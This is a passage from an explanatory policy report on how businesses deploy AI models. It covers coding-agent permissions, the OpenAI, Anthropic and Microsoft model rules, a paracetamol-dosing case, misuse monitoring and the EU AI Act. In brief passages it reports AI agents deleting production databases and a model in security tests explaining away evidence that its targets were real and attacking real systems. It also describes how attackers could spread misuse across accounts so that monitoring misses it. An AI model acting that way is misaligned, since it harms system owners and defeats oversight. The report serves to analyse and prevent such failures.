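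Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

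In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict from one task how a team will behave in another. Combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable approach, but it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points below a single agent. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams of Opus 4.1 above the single agent's ethics score.

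All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved deleting live data. Appointing an agent as safety lead is also just another written rule, since it works only if the agent does its job. The booking company could reasonably appoint one to test each release, with the power to stop it, but should not give that agent the production password, because it would then be able to do the most damage.

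### Whether tight permissions defeat the purpose

The obvious objection is that every ban and approval prompt makes an agent less useful, because its value comes from working without supervision. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since keen users may have adopted it first, but waiting for approvals clearly takes time.

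Heavy restrictions can also reduce safety, because people bypass them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Engineers can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

The objection is strong against requiring approval for every command, but weak against most of the limits that would have helped Lemkin and PocketOS. An agent with its own development database can delete and rebuild tables without asking anyone. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion does not slow the agent and mainly requires some extra storage. Both limits make it safer to give the agent more freedom elsewhere.

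Some work requires access to production. If the booking system fails, an agent that can see only a development copy may be unable to find the cause. Read-only access to live data would often be enough for the diagnosis, though patients' details raise privacy questions. For the repair, an engineer could give the agent access to the affected service for an hour and have a colleague check the planned change, similar to the peer review Amazon now requires.

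A founder working alone, with no colleague to ask, may not know that a token gives access to the whole account. Such customers depend on the defaults that companies like Replit and Railway choose. Railway already offered safer tokens when PocketOS lost its database, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The platform can change that default once for all its customers, and the few who need broader access can ask for it.

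## How businesses adapt a developer's rules to their own service

Companies that make language models choose defaults for all their customers, including how a model answers and what it refuses. They publish these in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own MAI models. A hospital that buys a chatbot built on one of these models gets the developer's rules with it, and can add its own as standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

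In OpenAI's documents, "developer" means a deployer such as this hospital.

### What is fixed and what a deployer can change

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or by the user's age. The deployer's instructions rank third and the user's fourth. Guidelines rank last, and the model may drop them because of context alone. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

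Every default in the Spec has one of these levels, which determines who can change it. A deployer can explicitly switch off a developer-level default, but a user cannot. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the two versions and found the chain of command, which ranks these levels, fundamentally unchanged.

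OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. OpenAI also added a root rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. This addresses the mistake in Anthropic's security tests, where Claude attacked real systems after reading that it was in a simulation.

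Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on ranking, but it keeps a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. Under the January 2026 constitution, deployers may narrow or widen Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and Claude should scrutinise requests to loosen a default more than requests to tighten one. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. These take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution. The law professor Yuval Shany observes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though he finds its definitions, examples and rankings concrete enough to be useful.

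Microsoft ranks its Code first, then the deployer's policies, then the user's instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), deployers and users can customise a model but cannot override the Code's Absolute Constraints or Human Control Requirements. The Absolute Constraints cover help with weapons, child abuse material, mass surveillance and similar harms. Under the Human Control Requirements, a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must stay within its authorised scope.

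| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for deployers | Root and system rules | Hard constraints and Anthropic's bounds on customisation | Absolute Constraints and Human Control Requirements |
| Open to deployers | Defaults at the three lower levels | Default behaviour within the bounds | Behaviour outside the two fixed parts |
| Left to the model | What an instruction is for, and when context displaces a guideline | Most cases, guided by principles and reasons | Whether the risk of harm outweighs the cost of refusing |

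All three documents give deployers a lot of freedom to adapt the developer's rules. OpenAI justified this in 2025 on the assumption that businesses with overly restrictive rules would lose customers. That may be true of a travel app, which a tourist can delete. But a nurse whose hospital's tool refuses too many questions cannot switch to another hospital's tool, so the hospital needs to give its staff some other way to challenge a rule.

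A default that suits most people can also be wrong in a particular setting. In an example from the new Spec, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for a chicken pad thai, and the model finds a severe peanut allergy in an old order confirmation. The model should ask the user before telling the restaurant about the allergy, and thezvi agrees with this default. In a hospital, the same caution about private information could be dangerous. A tool that finds a penicillin allergy in an old letter should tell the pharmacy at once. The default is at user level, so the hospital can override it with one sentence, but someone there has to know that it exists.

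### A question about paracetamol

Suppose three services built on the same model receive the question "What is the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day?" The usual answer is four grams, or eight standard tablets. This is too much for some people, including some very light adults.

At the hospital, a nurse asks about the dose for a patient who weighs 41 kg. The hospital wants the tool to calculate it from the hospital's prescribing guide without telling the nurse to consult a professional. In the pharmacy app, a customer with flu asks about her own dose, and she may also be taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The pharmacy wants the app to give the packet limit, ask about other medicines and refer her to a pharmacist. The general chatbot has no instructions about medicines and no information about who is asking.

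Under OpenAI's system, whether a business can change a rule depends on the rule's level. In February 2025, the Model Spec had a rule about providing information without giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* places at developer level. A hospital can explicitly switch off a rule at that level for its nurses, and a pharmacy can keep it and add its own questions. A general chatbot asked about a medicine would give the usual dose limit and the main warnings without deciding what the user should take. A user who types "I'm a doctor, skip the caution" could not remove the rule, because user instructions rank below developer-level rules.

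The hospital also has to tell the model who is asking. According to OpenAI's 2025 text, the model cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the deployer when it runs in another company's app.

Anthropic leaves more to Claude's assessment of the evidence. Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude may give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people can pose as doctors to get around its safeguards. An instruction from the hospital that only clinicians can log in is better evidence than a sentence typed into a public chatbot. The difference would hardly matter for a question about paracetamol, since the limit is on the packet, but it would matter more if someone asked how far a nurse can raise a dying patient's morphine.

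Neither fixed part of Microsoft's draft concerns ordinary medicines, so the hospital's or pharmacy's policy would largely determine the model's answer. In the general chatbot, the model would weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how directly the answer could contribute to it. It would presumably give the limit printed on the packet. Microsoft also plans to test whether its models avoid false reassurance and refuse to make high-stakes personal decisions for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A model that passed these tests could state the limit but would not tell a worried user that exceeding it was harmless.

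The three documents would therefore probably lead to similar answers, but none of them would provide the most important number, the hospital's own limit for a 41 kg patient. Only the hospital can supply that, and it has to replace the prescribing guide in the tool whenever the guide changes. The model also has to rely largely on the hospital's description of the setting. If the instructions say that every user is a nurse, and the hospital later puts the tool on tablets at patients' bedsides, the model will keep treating patients as nurses until someone corrects the instructions.

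A harder case is when the pharmacy's customer writes that she has already taken twelve tablets today. The app's instructions are to give the packet limit and refer other questions to the pharmacist, who starts work at nine the next morning. If the model follows them literally, it will tell her that the limit is eight tablets and that she can ask the pharmacist tomorrow, but she needs urgent medical advice, even if she feels well.

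Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life may be at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. OpenAI commits to making safety-critical information easy to access in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, but only encourages other companies to do the same in theirs. According to thezvi, the October 2026 revision left these commitments unchanged.

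OpenAI's new guidance on the purpose of instructions would probably still lead its model to the right answer. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. The model checks whether she wants to make an exception when she asks for a chocolate fondant, but not when she orders cupcakes for her child's class. A model that can tell these orders apart should also be able to distinguish an overdose from the situations the pharmacy wrote its rule for. But the pharmacy has no good reason to rely on this when it can add an instruction to send anyone who has exceeded the limit to urgent care immediately.

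### Judgement and human control

The twelve tablets illustrate OpenAI's reason for relying more on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions do not cover. thezvi quotes a passage from the Spec saying that a literal model fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate".

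The Spec also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on it. The model may suggest that a user will regret an angry email, but should not treat this prediction as the user's decision. It also may not use its judgement to extend its own authority. In one of Clubic's examples, a user lets ChatGPT book a business trip to London within 24 hours for up to $4,000. The model must keep to both limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

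Microsoft's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft cites the recent hacking by AI agents as proof that "there's no time to waste". A model must fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking Microsoft's code of conduct, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains. Microsoft accepts that putting control first may make its models less general, autonomous or capable.

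Each company has a good argument about a different kind of failure. In the pharmacy, the danger comes from a poorly considered instruction, and a model with good judgement can compensate for it. In the security tests, Mythos 5 used its reasoning to explain away evidence that its targets were real, and a model that stopped would have been much safer. A deployer should therefore consider how much harm a failed task would do in its own setting. If a coding agent abandons a change to an app, an engineer can try again the next day, so a strong preference for stopping does little harm.

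Stopping a model partway through a task can also create a hazard. In one of Microsoft's planned tests, someone interrupts a file transfer, and the model should stop without undoing the completed steps on its own. This leaves a person to decide whether to finish or reverse the transfer. But if the files are a ward's prescriptions, they may now be split between the old and new systems, and a nurse who checks only one may miss a dose. The hospital needs a procedure specifying who completes or reverses the transfer and which system the ward uses until then.

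The two documents differ less than the companies' explanations suggest. OpenAI's revised Spec has a new section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown, which thezvi welcomes. Microsoft leaves its models to judge how harmful most requests are. The main difference is what the model should do when no permitted action achieves the user's purpose, and even there OpenAI sometimes agrees with Microsoft. In another of Clubic's examples, ChatGPT has to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. It must not invent a death in the family, and should instead report that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay.

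### Whether models follow the rules

None of this guarantees how a model will behave. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its Code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI and Microsoft are both developing tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Spec, which includes rules for conflicting instructions. Microsoft's first method covers 15 behaviours, such as transparency and support for human autonomy, and breaks each into smaller features that an assessor can score. InfoCom reports that the published examples are artificial conversations written with one of Microsoft's own models, and that Microsoft expects many of the behaviours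 to conflict with each other.

A pharmacy needs to know whether the model will keep following the pharmacy's instructions when a customer pushes against them. There is little public evidence on this. In the replays of Anthropic's security tests, a reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns. A model's behavior in the middle of an attack is a poor guide to its behavior with a customer, but the result is a reason to test an instruction late in a conversation as well as at the start.

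The pharmacy could do this itself. A pharmacist might write 30 conversations in which the customer claims to be a nurse, insists her doctor has approved ten tablets, asks for a child's dose halfway through a chat about hay fever, or mentions in passing that she has taken too many. The pharmacy would run each conversation several times, and the pharmacist would mark the answers. She should count broken rules separately from needless refusals, because a stricter instruction may reduce one and increase the other.

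The test is useful only if its cases are difficult. thezvi's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its examples have overdetermined answers, with several principles pointing the same way, so a model or reader cannot learn from them what to do when principles conflict. A pharmacy's test would have the same flaw if every customer in it politely asked for the packet limit.

The pharmacy should repeat the test at regular intervals and whenever the developer replaces the model. According to its 2025 text, OpenAI may insert system messages that steer the model's behaviour, and deployers may not know these exist. The app's answers could therefore change even if the pharmacy changes nothing.

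### Conditions on high-risk uses

Developers also impose conditions directly on deployers, through usage policies that they accept when they buy access. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, sets extra requirements for fields such as health care, law, insurance and finance when a model's output goes to consumers. A qualified professional must review advice before the consumer receives it, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

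Microsoft's conditions for its AI services include security and data requirements. Customers must give any notices and obtain any consents the law requires, control access to the service, and authenticate users properly. The restrictions also apply to applications that act autonomously, so a deployer cannot avoid them by removing people from the process.

In the paracetamol example, these policies affect the pharmacy most. The hospital's tool answers a nurse, a professional who can check the dose before she gives it, while the pharmacy's app answers a consumer. Repeating the limit on the packet is arguably just information, but telling this customer how many tablets she can take with her cold remedy is advice, and under Anthropic's policy a professional would have to review it first. For questions at ten in the evening, the pharmacy either pays a pharmacist to be on call or restricts the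 app to what is on the packet.

A developer's general condition can make a deployer write a procedure for its own service, but the developer does not see whether the procedure works. A pharmacist who has approved 200 correct AI answers may stop reading them closely, so the pharmacy could plant errors to test whether she catches them. A hospital could test doctors who use AI scribes in the same way.

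### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A developer can't detect customers who break its rules, or criminals who use a customer's account, without some record of what people do with its models. Many regulated firms had "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic analysed each exchange and then discarded it. When Anthropic released two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it began to keep the data for 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

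Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reason for retaining records. The most sophisticated misuse can consist of many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and each exchange may look harmless on its own. A thief with a stolen password can also send requests that look normal individually. Monitoring software can recognise these patterns only if the records are stored long enough to compare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic did not argue for 30 days in particular.

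Many customers understood this reasoning but struggled to use models on those terms. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Firms also objected to having Anthropic's staff review suspicious exchanges. Strict rules often limit who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. The firms already had staff with the training and clearance to see them.

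Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent activity for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security quoted a security chief at Wells Fargo as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The software sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

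Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, whether to use their own keys, and whether to have review fully automated, with no Anthropic staff involved in it. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until then. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls OpenAI's version Private Safety Processing.

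Local review helps because a bank's staff can find out things Anthropic could not tell from the text alone, such as whether a request to analyse malware came from the bank's security team or an intruder with a stolen password.

But with fully automated review, Anthropic's staff no longer read the flagged exchanges. They cannot judge whether an alert was correct, and they do not learn whether anyone acted on it unless the customer tells them. Anthropic's announcement includes no requirement that customers report back. A developer needs to know about false alarms and missed cases to improve its detection software, so the software may improve more slowly. The lack of review by Anthropic's staff is more serious if the misuse comes from inside the customer's organisation, since the person who receives the alert may be responsible for the misuse or work with whoever is.

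An attacker could also spread the work over stolen accounts at several companies. Each company's staff would see only a few odd requests, and nobody would see the whole attack unless Anthropic's software compared activity between customers or the companies shared their alerts. Anthropic also has not said how long the monitoring window is, which Help Net Security notes matters to anyone estimating what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

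The arrangement suits a large bank with security staff on duty at night. Anthropic designed it with such customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small hospital could store the records just as easily, but an alert that arrives on a weekend night might go unread until Monday. Before taking over the alerts, the hospital should name someone to receive them, a deputy, and someone with the authority to suspend an account immediately.

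The software would not warn the hospital about a wrong paracetamol dose, because that is neither an attack nor a sign of a stolen password. But if privacy rules allow it, a hospital pharmacist could sample dose questions from the stored records each month, compare the answers with the prescribing guide, and correct the tool's instructions where the answers and the guide differ.

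## How the EU AI Act and NIST divide the work between developer and deployer

A developer's usage policy binds only its own customers, and the developer can change it. The EU AI Act legally divides the work between developer and deployer, at least for the uses it classes as high-risk, such as helping to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework that any organisation may choose to adopt.

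The Act's word for the developer, "provider", is a legal status, and a deployer can acquire it by accident.

### What the Act requires of each side

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider starts from the system's "intended purpose", which Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes as the use the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must also estimate the risks of misuse it could reasonably foresee, and test the system against thresholds it set in advance. A passage of the preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds risks that arise between the system and its environment.

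The provider's duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through system design or technical information. For example, a provider cannot give a recruiter more time if she has only four minutes for each application.

The deployer learns about the system mainly from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires these to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people, and how people should oversee the system. They need to report its performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

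According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow these instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and check that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider (or distributor) and the national authority. An employer must also tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

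These duties do not require a private deployer to analyse the hazards of its own setting before it starts using the system. The provider analyses the product, and the deployer works from the provider's instructions. The paired NHS standards are stricter on this point because they require every hospital to write its own safety case.

The Act's closest equivalent to a deployment-specific safety procedure is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. The deployer describes where and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. It must update this description when the facts change, and send the results to the authority. But the duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services,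 and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. For example, a city council that screens job applicants with AI has to do the assessment, but a logistics company using the same tool does not, although data protection law may require it to assess the effects on privacy.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. An employer could do the last of these by giving a general chatbot half a page of instructions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. The organisation would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment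 that the tool complies with the Act.

According to Data Protection Report, the Commission considers a tool that sifts CVs high-risk even if a person checks its output, so the manager cannot avoid that classification by also reading every CV herself. The British regulator reportedly decided the opposite about AI scribes. The Commission's position seems safer, because there is little evidence that reviewers catch an AI system's errors.

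An amendment of July 2026 specifies that the original provider must give the new one sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant targeted access for testing. Breaching this duty can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the ceiling that Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives for most obligations. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms. An employer that ignores that sentence takes on all the provider's duties without the provider's information, so it would do better to buy a tool made for recruitment.

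What counts as a substantial modification is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June.

### Models without an intended purpose

A model such as Claude or GPT has no single intended purpose, so the Act cannot tie its developer's duties to one and regulates such models separately. Their developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its developer must also test it, reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

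Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part about who is responsible for systemic risk. Under the code, a developer must assign people to oversee the risk, manage it, support and monitor that work, and provide assurance that it is adequate. This assurance could fill the gap in internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found. All four responsibilities lie with the developer, so the code would help establish who there should have stopped a dangerous release, but not who at a hospital should have noticed that the translation app was failing in Somali.

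The EU AI Act also divides supervision. When one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises that company for most uses, while national authorities supervise its customers. The authorities must cooperate, but they could easily have the same gap in knowledge as the companies, with the AI Office knowing the product and national authorities knowing the setting in which it is used.

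### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the division described above is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and compliance was costing more than expected.

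| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025; a ban on AI-made sexual images without consent was added on 2 December 2026 |
| Support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models and manage systemic risk | Model developers | In force since August 2025 |
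| Tell people about AI interactions and AI-made content | Providers and deployers | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover the fourth row. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028, but some older systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer.

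If a provider starts selling a screening tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it. The preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same product, so a private employer that buys one in 2029 would apparently have no high-risk duties. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The exemption depends on the product's design, so an employer could start using the old tool on a new language or a new group of applicants without ending the exemption, although such a change can easily create a hazard. Many providers will probably lose the exemption when they replace the underlying model.

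In the meantime, European equality and data protection laws still apply to hiring, and the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states and collective agreements protect workers more strictly than the Act does.

### Job applications in Latvian

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Amsterdam starts selling a tool that ranks job applications. It has tested the tool on 40,000 applications, most of them in English, German or French and only 60 in Latvian. A logistics company in Riga uses it to rank 300 applications for accounting jobs, nearly all in Latvian.

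Latvian job titles change with the person's sex. A male accountant is a *grāmatvedis* and a female accountant is a *grāmatvede*. If the job advertisement uses the masculine form, a tool trained on little Latvian might match it less well with women's applications and rank them lower. The provider's published accuracy would not reveal this, because Latvian applications made up so little of the test that getting every one wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

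Who has broken the Act depends largely on what the instructions state:

| Instructions for use | Provider in Amsterdam | Employer in Riga |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian is supported | Probably in breach, because it hardly tested the tool for this setting | May use the tool but must monitor it |
| English, German and French only | Should still have foreseen Latvian applications if it sells in Latvia | In breach, because it did not follow the instructions |
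| No mention of languages | Probably in breach, because the instructions are incomplete | Cannot tell whether the instructions cover its use |

The first row rests on the European Commission's *Article 10* text, which requires training and test data to take account of the geographical and contextual setting in which the provider intends people to use the system. The law is least helpful in the third row. The employer is supposed to follow instructions that omit the fact it needs, and the provider might argue that separate results for Latvian were not "appropriate". Official guidance does not settle this yet. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on each side's duties will follow.

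The employer probably does not become a provider just by giving the tool Latvian applications, since it has not changed the system. But it might well become one, with the heaviest duties, if it trains the tool further on its own Latvian applications. That gives the employer a reason to avoid further training, even though it is the step most likely to improve the tool.

Even if nobody in Riga had read the instructions, the provider could prevent much of the trouble by having the tool detect applications in unsupported languages and send them to a person.

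The employer can also find the fault without understanding the model. Before the tool is first used, a recruiter could copy 50 old applications and switch the applicant's gender in each copy, changing only the name and gendered word endings. If the tool consistently ranks the women's versions lower, the recruiter has found the fault within a day or two.

Ordinary monitoring would probably miss it. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 applications never sees a qualified woman ranked 200th, much as a doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note has trouble noticing what the note leaves out. The recruiter should therefore read a random sample of the low-ranked applications each week, without seeing their scores. She needs to read Latvian well and have the authority to switch the tool off. The Act's requirement of competence and authority arguably covers both.

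Suppose she finds that the tool has discriminated against women. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident under the Act, so the employer would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authority. The provider could then warn its other customers in Latvia. But the employer would also be reporting its own discrimination, which gives it a reason not to look. The amended Act lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check for bias under strict conditions, but explicitly does not require them to.

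If this happened in December 2026, none of the provider or deployer duties in the table of instructions would apply. A woman who was rejected would have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law, and she might never find out that the tool misread her job title.

### NIST's framework and its profiles

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It creates no legal duties and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The framework lists desirable outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the setting and the people the system could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks, including how to switch the system off. Developers and deployers work from the same list, each for the parts it controls. The framework notes that the two may measure risk differently and that a developer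 might not disclose its methods.

Suppose an employer in Miami buys the same screening tool and receives many applications in Haitian Creole. Under NIST's "map" function, it would record this before using the tool. Under "measure", it would ask how far the developer's results apply outside the conditions in which the tool was developed. Under "manage", it would decide who reads those applications if the results don't apply well enough. This is closer to a proper hazard analysis than anything the EU AI Act requires of a private employer, but NIST's framework is voluntary, so the employer doesn't have to do any of it.

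A profile adapts the general list to a technology, a sector or a particular use. NIST's framework gives hiring as an example of a use that could have its own profile. The best-known profile, from July 2024, covers a technology, generative AI. It describes twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. One of the risks includes worse performance in some languages than in others, so the employer in Miami would find its problem described there, but not a way to test for it in Haitian Creole.

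In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which builds on its separate Cybersecurity Framework. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

Other organisations can write profiles too. The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology, with funding from the US Department of Labor, published an AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework in September 2024 that comes closer to the employer's needs. It draws on NIST's framework and is meant for employers that use AI in hiring, with particular attention to disabled applicants. Its subjects include choosing vendors, human oversight and monitoring. It covers all hiring, so the employer would still have to add the languages itself.

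A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a reason to use NIST's work. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This is evidence that legislators trust the profile, but there is much less evidence on whether companies that follow it treat applicants more fairly.

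A voluntary framework can also change under a new administration. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from the framework. An employer that relies on the framework to find bias should check which version it is using.

### Whether deployers can do their share

Critics of this division object that deployers lack the information and skill for their part of the work. EU legislators have partly accepted this objection. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In the preamble of the 2026 amendment, legislators say this requirement is not suitable for every organisation and burdens smaller ones. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

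Most digital tools in the English health service lack the required safety cases, even though NHS organisations have clinical safety officers. This supports the critics. A logistics company has no such officer, and its personnel manager may have bought the screening tool because she had too little time to read applications.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93* gives the Act's view that deployers are "best placed" to understand how people will actually use a system. This is true in the Riga case, where only the employer knows that its advertisement used the masculine form, that most of its applicants are women, and that its recruiter stops reading after the first 30. The provider in Amsterdam could not discover these facts from there, however good its engineers were.

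The reply shows that the deployer has to take part, but not that it can do everything the law assigns to it. An employer can describe its applicants and read a sample of rejections, but it probably can't tell whether 60 test applications were enough or why the tool misreads a word. The provider could help by publishing results for each language and supplying pairs of test applications for the employer to run with its own advertisement.

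The Act does not guarantee this help. A company that becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose can usually demand access for testing, while an ordinary deployer is entitled only to instructions and a system it can interpret. An employer should therefore ask for the language results and a trial before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

A private employer could also borrow from the rules for public bodies by voluntarily filling in the questionnaire that the AI Office has to produce for the fundamental rights assessment. The questionnaire is meant to be simple. In Riga, the question about which groups the tool is likely to affect might have prompted someone to mention women who apply in Latvian before the tool ranked any of them.

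## What aviation, nuclear power and surgery learned about rules and discretion

A deployer that writes a procedure also has to decide how closely its staff must follow it. Airlines, nuclear power stations and hospitals faced this question long before they had AI, and researchers have studied how well their rules worked.

### Two models of safety rules

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed the literature since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two conflicting views of them.

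In the first model, experts work out the safe way to do a job and impose it on staff as a limit on their freedom. The rules are fixed and supposed to cover everything, and managers try to suppress violations. In the second model, the staff are the experts. Rules are local and change with experience, and skill at the job is largely the ability to adapt them to different situations.

The best argument for the first model is that a rule can contain knowledge that nobody could get from their own work. A nurse may never see a surgeon operate on the wrong patient, but people who study thousands of operations know how it happens. Rules also help people remember the steps under pressure and let colleagues predict each other's actions. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, give the example of which side of the road to drive on, where even a driver's good judgement would be useless unless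 everyone else shared it.

The second model starts from the fact that no one can foresee every situation. Hale and colleagues observe that almost all rules have exceptions, and that following a detailed rule can be dangerous in a situation it does not fit. Organisations tend to add a rule after an accident that no existing rule covered, so the rule book grows and staff find it harder to know what is in it. Staff also have to meet deadlines and budgets, which are usually left out of the safety rules.

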